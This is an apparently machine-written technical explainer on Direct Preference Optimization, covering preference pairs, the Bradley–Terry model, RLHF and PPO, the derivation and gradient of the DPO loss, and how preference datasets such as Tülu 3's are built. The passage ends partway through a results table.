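# Direct Preference Optimization: training on preferences, known failures, and comparison with test-time alignment

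## Preference data, reward models and the objective DPO starts from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response someone judged better. Training raises the model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, which developers had until then used for the same goal. Developers soon adopted it, using it for the open chat model Zephyr-β in October 2023 and later for Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

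Test-time alignment methods change how a model generates text without changing its weights. Researchers who propose such methods usually compare them with a baseline model trained by DPO.

DPO takes its objective from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more laborious procedure, so readers need to understand RLHF to understand most of what DPO does.

### How a model scores a whole response

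A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product of token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give in this form (with slightly different symbols):

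$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$, and $\pi$ is the model. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response's probability is their product, 0.36, and its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms (−0.69, −0.22 and −0.11), or −1.02. No term in the sum can be positive, so long responses nearly always score lower than short ones. For example, 200 tokens at probability 0.8 each score about −45. This makes a raw log-probability a poor measure of quality. It becomes useful when compared with the log-probability of the same response under a different model, and DPO relies on this comparison.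 Computing the log-probability of an existing response takes one pass of the model over the text, with no generation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises this sum for example responses written by people or stronger models. The loss covers only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the internet. After SFT, the model answers that it is Paris.

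However, SFT data contains only examples to imitate and no examples of what to avoid. Good demonstrations are also expensive to write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for an update. The preferred reply apologises for the delay and promises to sort the matter out quickly. The dispreferred reply tells the customer that stuff happens and the package will get there when it gets there. A language model labelled this pair, following a short instruction to favour courteous, clear and concise replies, but a human could also do this.

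The preferred reply doesn't tell the customer where the order is. A preference label only marks the better of two responses, and both may be bad.

Labels are noisy too. Nobody disputes the late-parcel case, but Lambert also asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and neither poem is objectively better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

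The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn such judgements into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

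The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the first response has reward 3 and the second has reward 2. The gap is 1, so the probability that the first is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because adding a constant to both leaves the gap unchanged. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

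The labellers' agreement rate gives a rough estimate of the reward gap between responses. Two independent labellers who each pick the better response with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73% requires $p$ to be about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.7. Real pairs vary, and for some the labellers' choices are close to random.

The Bradley–Terry model simplifies greatly by assuming that all labellers share one reward scale. If half of them strongly prefer warm replies and the other half strongly prefer curt ones, the model assigns a warm and a curt reply nearly equal rewards, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

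### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT remains the standard example of the full procedure. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The InstructGPT team first ran SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. It then collected rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in the labellers' place.

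A reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training fits it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. A reward model that can't tell the two responses apart has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss falls to 0.31, and with a gap of 1 in the wrong direction it rises to 1.31. DPO's loss has the same shape, with a different quantity in place of $r_\phi$.

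For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same prompt share many responses. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch element fixed the overfitting. The team also shifted the rewards so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which is harmless because only differences between rewards matter.

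The third stage trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one from SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Suppose a response has a reward of 2, and its log-probability is −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024)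 reports for reinforcement-learning runs, the penalty is 0.5, which leaves 1.5. In theory, this objective has an exact solution, and DPO's loss comes from rearranging that solution.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is only an approximation, reliable only on text similar to its training data. The summarisation team found that its larger reward model was biased towards long summaries. When labellers had improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy that maximises such a score will learn to pad its summaries. To test the effect of optimising further against the reward model, the team trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more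 optimisation, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

The KL penalty also serves to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the idea to language models, the penalty also partly defined the task, because labellers in the style experiments judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

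### PPO and its cost

Generation picks discrete tokens, so gradients can't pass from the reward back through the sampled text. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates from each partial response how much reward the finished one will earn. Each token then gets an "advantage", which is positive if the outcome was better than estimated and negative if it was worse. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, but it clips the update so that moving a token's probability beyond a small range around its old value doesn't improve the objective further. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* applies the reward model's score only at the last token and the KL penalty at every token.

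This process requires four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In the summarisation project, the policy, reward model and value model were the same size, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

Generation is usually a larger burden than memory in PPO. SFT can reuse the same fixed text, but PPO needs new responses each time the policy changes. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured generation at 65–72% of the time per training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier figures of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. These figures come mostly from training on reasoning problems, where responses are long, and the share is lower for short responses.

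PPO takes much more computation than SFT but far less than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, SFT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO used 60, about twelve times as much. Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 used 3,640. PPO therefore adds little for a company that has already pretrained its own model. For a group that fine-tunes a downloaded model, PPO can easily be most of the computation, and it also requires additional engineering work.

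### Best-of-N, win rates and judges

Best-of-N sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model. It draws N responses from an unchanged model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training beyond the reward model itself, but with N = 16 every prompt requires sixteen generations and sixteen scorings for as long as the system is in use. It also moves the output distribution less than one might expect, since the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16. The RLHF Book describes best-of-N sampling as a common baseline for RLHF methods.

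Researchers mostly compare methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's response to another's. In the summarisation project, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the rate was 43%. Both rates are measured against the reference summaries, so neither shows how often the small model would beat the large one directly. The models trained with feedback also wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length cut their win rates by about five percentage points.

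Human judges are slow and expensive, so many evaluations now use a strong language model to choose the better of two responses. Lambert points to evidence that models like GPT-4 favour longer responses and responses that resemble their own output. Since language models often label the training pairs too, a method can score well by teaching a model to match these preferences, even if human readers would notice little improvement.

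### What DPO removes and what test-time alignment removes

DPO removes the separate reward model, the value model and the sampling inside the training loop. It keeps the policy, the frozen reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs, and each training step only computes log-probabilities of existing text. Test-time alignment instead avoids weight updates. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) reports that the heavy computation of PPO and similar algorithms motivated this approach too. Many test-time methods still need a reward model during generation, however, so they add computation to every response, whereas DPO does its alignment computation once, in advance. Both approaches let a developer with preference data avoid reinforcement learning, which makes DPO a natural baseline for test-time methods. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which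 proposes a test-time method, includes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with DPO in its experiments, alongside several decoding methods.

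## Deriving the DPO loss and its gradient

Researchers knew the exact solution to the RLHF objective before DPO, and deriving it takes only a few lines of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting loss contains only log-probabilities, so a developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs.

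### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$, a reward function $r$ and a positive $\beta$. The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from $\pi$, so the reward and the penalty in the RLHF objective fit inside one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation with the same solution:

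$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the denominator. However, the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

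$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right] - \log Z(x) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

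The term $\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence is left to minimise. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$. The same argument applies to each prompt separately, provided the policy can take any distribution for each one.

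Each response's optimal probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. The Bayesian interpretation also covers test-time alignment, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution close to the posterior, while decoding-time methods aim to sample from it directly.

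### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

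The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.776$, and dividing its entries by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. B becomes more probable than A. A loses probability despite its positive reward, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.329 here.

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a KL divergence of 0.205, so the objective's value is 1.329. This equals $\beta \log Z$, as the derivation predicts. Keeping the reference model unchanged gives 1.1. Always answering with B gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence is $\log(1/0.3) = 1.204$, so at this $\beta$ the objective is only 0.796, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. If $\beta$ is lowered to 0.1, always answering with B scores higher than the reference model, and the optimal policy chooses B with probability above 0.999.

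### Turning the solution around

Building the optimal policy from the closed form is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of exactly 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation.

They avoid computing it by solving for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides of the closed form gives

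$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Rearranging and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This is the change of variables at the centre of DPO. It recovers A's reward as $-0.329 + 1.329 = 1$.

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

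$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the example, the log-ratios of B and A differ by $0.671 - (-0.329) = 1$, which matches the gap between their rewards of 2 and 1. The log-ratios of B and C differ by 2, and those of A and C by 1, which also match the gaps between their rewards.

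Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$, written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

### The loss

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, because nobody knows the true reward. The preference labels carry information about it, however, and maximum likelihood is the standard way to extract that information. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Each response then has an *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and DPO minimises the negative log-probability of the observed labels:

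$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from RLHF with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's output.

Computing the loss for one pair takes four log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response −42 and the dispreferred response −34, and after some training the policy gives them −40 and −35. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. The loss fell even though the policy still gives the dispreferred response about 150 times the probability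 of the preferred one, because the loss depends on how far each log-probability has moved from its reference value.

In the three-response example, minimising this loss recovers the optimal RLHF policy without calculating any rewards or $Z$. With true rewards of 2 for B and 1 for A, labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time. Over many such labels, the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference is also 73%, which requires a margin of 1. The loss at that point is 0.582 rather than zero because the labels are uncertain. This margin makes B's probability $(0.3/0.5)\,e^{1} = 1.631$ times A's. Fitting the comparisons between C and A in the same way makes C's probability $(0.2/0.5)\,e^{-1} = 0.147$ times A's. The three probabilities sum to 1, so A's is $1/2.778 = 0.360$, B's is 0.587 and C's is 0.053.

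Rafailov and colleagues also give a version of the loss for complete rankings of several responses, where $Z(x)$ cancels in the same way. Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less than the pairwise version.

### In what sense the model is a reward model

DPO learns a reward, stored as the difference between two sets of log-probabilities, even though it seems to train only a policy. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this reward. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this part of DPO.

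Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. Rafailov and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Preferences depend only on reward differences, so they can't distinguish between equivalent rewards. A developer who wants only the best policy doesn't need to distinguish between them either, because equivalent rewards share an optimal policy. The factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator of the closed form and $Z(x)$, so it cancels.

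Theorem 1 states that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, every such class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same class, and by the change of variables it equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (11, 12, 10) both become (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329).

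Each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If a class contained two, with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, then $\pi'(y\mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must be 1, and the two rewards are the same.

The implicit reward also explains why DPO needs no reinforcement learning stage. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ gives $\pi_\theta$, with $Z(x) = 1$, so throughout training the policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. When training starts, the implicit reward is zero for every response, and the best policy for a reward of zero is the reference model. RLHF first learns a reward and then optimizes a policy for it, whereas each DPO update changes both at once. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference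 Learning*, use this fact to reduce the comparison between the methods to the question of which one learns the better reward.

A trained DPO model can therefore score any response, including text it didn't generate, with one forward pass through the policy and one through the reference model. The scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because preference labels contain no information about $f(x)$.

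A model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model can't generate correct answers itself. If training doubles the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion, the answer's implicit reward becomes positive, but the model will still almost never produce it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the 98.0% achieved by an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. When asked to generate routes, the model produced no correct ones.

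Theorem 1 concerns which rewards a policy can express, but training on limited data may still find a poor reward. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models, which compute the score from the language model's internal representation of the whole text, with implicit ones, which compute it from token probabilities. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The implicit reward models were less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers attribute the weakness to a reliance on particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise the reward of another with the same meaning in different words, and can even lower it.

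### The gradient

Write $u$ for the margin of one pair, so that the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. The logistic function has the derivative $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, and $1-\sigma(u) = \sigma(-u)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = -\frac{\sigma'(u)}{\sigma(u)}\,\nabla_\theta u = -\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\nabla_\theta u = -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants with a gradient of zero. That leaves

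$$\nabla_\theta u = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Combining the two and averaging over the data gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

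The derivation in the DPO paper's appendix swaps the preferred and dispreferred responses, so anyone checking this against the paper should use the signs in its main text.

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket pushes towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the dispreferred response. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the push. Lambert labels it "how wrong" in *Lecture 6*. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. If the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round by 3, the weight is 0.95, and if it ranks the pair correctly by 3, the weight is 0.05. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward gets wrong, which will include some whose labels are wrong.

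The weight also lets $\beta$ limit drift from the reference model, since the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. The weight falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches about 2.9. To reach that margin, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by about 6 with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 29 with $\beta = 0.1$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy drift much further before the weight becomes this small.

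DPO gives every token within a response the same coefficient, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the weight and $\beta$ multiply the whole sum (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). PPO, by contrast, estimates a separate advantage for each token. If a response loses a comparison because of a rude phrase, DPO gives the harmless words around it the same coefficient as the phrase itself. However, if both responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly.

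### What happens without the weighting

Rafailov and colleagues also tried an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones without DPO's per-example weight. The resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over in its summaries of Reddit posts. They print two such outputs and give no failure rate. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because they considered its responses meaningless, but kept it in a simpler experiment on writing positive film reviews.

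Direct Preference Optimization attributes the failure of the unweighted loss to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, and the algebra supports this explanation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards reducing it can improve without limit. In DPO, the weight on the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight, so removing the weight also removes the only tie between the policy and its starting point.

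The same problem occurs with noisy labels for B and A. When 73% of labels favour B and 27% favour A, DPO's opposing pushes balance at a margin of 1. Without the weight, and with equal coefficients on the two terms, the pushes stay at 73 to 27 however large the margin becomes, so training would keep driving A's probability towards zero even though some labels favour it.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

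The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under ideal conditions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, assuming that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, that the policy class contains DPO's best solution, and that both methods optimise exactly. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for unlimited data when the reward models can express the true reward and the policies the optimal policy.

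The equivalence therefore rests on four assumptions, and each can fail:

- The policy class can represent the optimal policy. The closed form assumes a free choice of probability for every response, but a real network has a fixed number of weights shared across all prompts.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy and colleagues call this unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, although they adopt it for most of their analysis.
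- The data cover the relevant responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs broader coverage than online reinforcement learning to guarantee the optimal policy.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss. Real runs stop early and use a limited number of labels.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the RLHF optimum must itself give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This isn't guaranteed. Comparing the closed form for two responses gives

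$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the worse response strongly enough, or $\beta$ is large enough, the first term outweighs the reward gap. With $\beta = 5$ in the three-response example, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.485 and B a probability of 0.356, although B has the higher reward.

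However, the derivation of DPO doesn't need this condition. At $\beta = 5$, $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of B and A is still 1, the true reward gap. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, the RLHF optimum still minimises the DPO loss. The condition of Yang and colleagues determines whether that optimum ranks the two responses as the labellers did. When it doesn't, a DPO run that matches RLHF perfectly still produces a policy that gives the worse response a higher probability.

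## Preparing preference pairs and running the training

The training code for DPO is short and varies little between developers, who differ far more in how they build the preference pairs. Lambert considers the data and the starting model far more important than the choice between DPO and its many variants.

### Prompts, labels and judges

Most open recipes now use a language model to label the pairs. A typical example is Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt, the developers drew four models at random from a pool and had each write a response (*Tulu 3*, 2024). GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and the developers picked the dispreferred one at random from those with lower means.

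*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the GPT-4o ratings for this dataset cost about $10,000. Human labels for its roughly 270,000 pairs would have cost far more. They are worth paying for when the goal is to match a particular group of users, or when a model can't judge the answer. But human labels are also inconsistent, and the labellers in OpenAI's projects often disagreed with each other. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 and human annotators agree around 65% of the time.

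The choice among strong judges seems to matter little. The Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 70B. However, judges that share a bias would also produce similar scores. Besides the biases towards length and their own style described earlier, model judges tend to favour heavy formatting. Lambert notes that the length and style biases make the preferred side of a dataset slightly more likely to contain text from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style. DPO can't separate these traits from quality, because the labels reward both.

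A few findings from Tülu 3 help with choosing prompts:

- New prompts are worth more than new pairs for old prompts. Expanding a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts left the average score about the same.
- Prompts that the model hadn't seen during SFT gave slightly better results than reused ones, and the best mix contained both.
- Pairs aimed at a skill don't always improve it. Special sets for mathematics and code failed to raise scores on those subjects, while one for following precise instructions succeeded.

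The developers built the instruction-following set without a judge. They took a prompt with several constraints, had GPT-4o relax one, and generated a response to the altered prompt. That response breaks a constraint in the original prompt, so it serves as the dispreferred one.

Developers should also remove training prompts that overlap with the evaluation sets. The Tülu 3 team searched for shared runs of eight tokens and counted a test question as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of it.

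### On-policy and off-policy responses

On-policy responses come from the model that DPO will train, normally the SFT checkpoint. Off-policy responses come from people or other models. Off-policy data are convenient because developers can download them and reuse them for any model. However, DPO adjusts the probabilities of the responses in its training data. If the model would almost never write either response in a pair, much of the training changes the probabilities of text that users will never see.

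To test this, the Tülu 3 team kept the prompts fixed and compared a fully off-policy dataset with one in which every pair had a response from the SFT model. They also tried a mixture of the two. Including on-policy responses raised the average score after DPO. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs, of which 19,444 (about 7%) came from the set labelled on-policy, 96,911 came from the off-policy set, and the rest came from other sources.

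On-policy data become stale as the policy changes. Online DPO deals with this by generating new responses during training, a step that standard DPO avoids.

### Delta learning: the case for contrast

Geng and colleagues argue that the quality of each response in a pair matters less than the difference between the two, which they call the delta. They hypothesize that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

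Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1. Pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

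The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that training can push formatting too far. The loss trains the model to prefer three headings to two, but nothing in it indicates that three are enough. In one output the researchers print, nearly every word is bold.

They then tried to replace the Tülu 3 preference data. They kept the prompts and the SFT model, but generated every preferred response with Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every dispreferred response with Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They always labelled the larger model's response as the better one, so they didn't need a judge. GPT-4o scored the preferred responses 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

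| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
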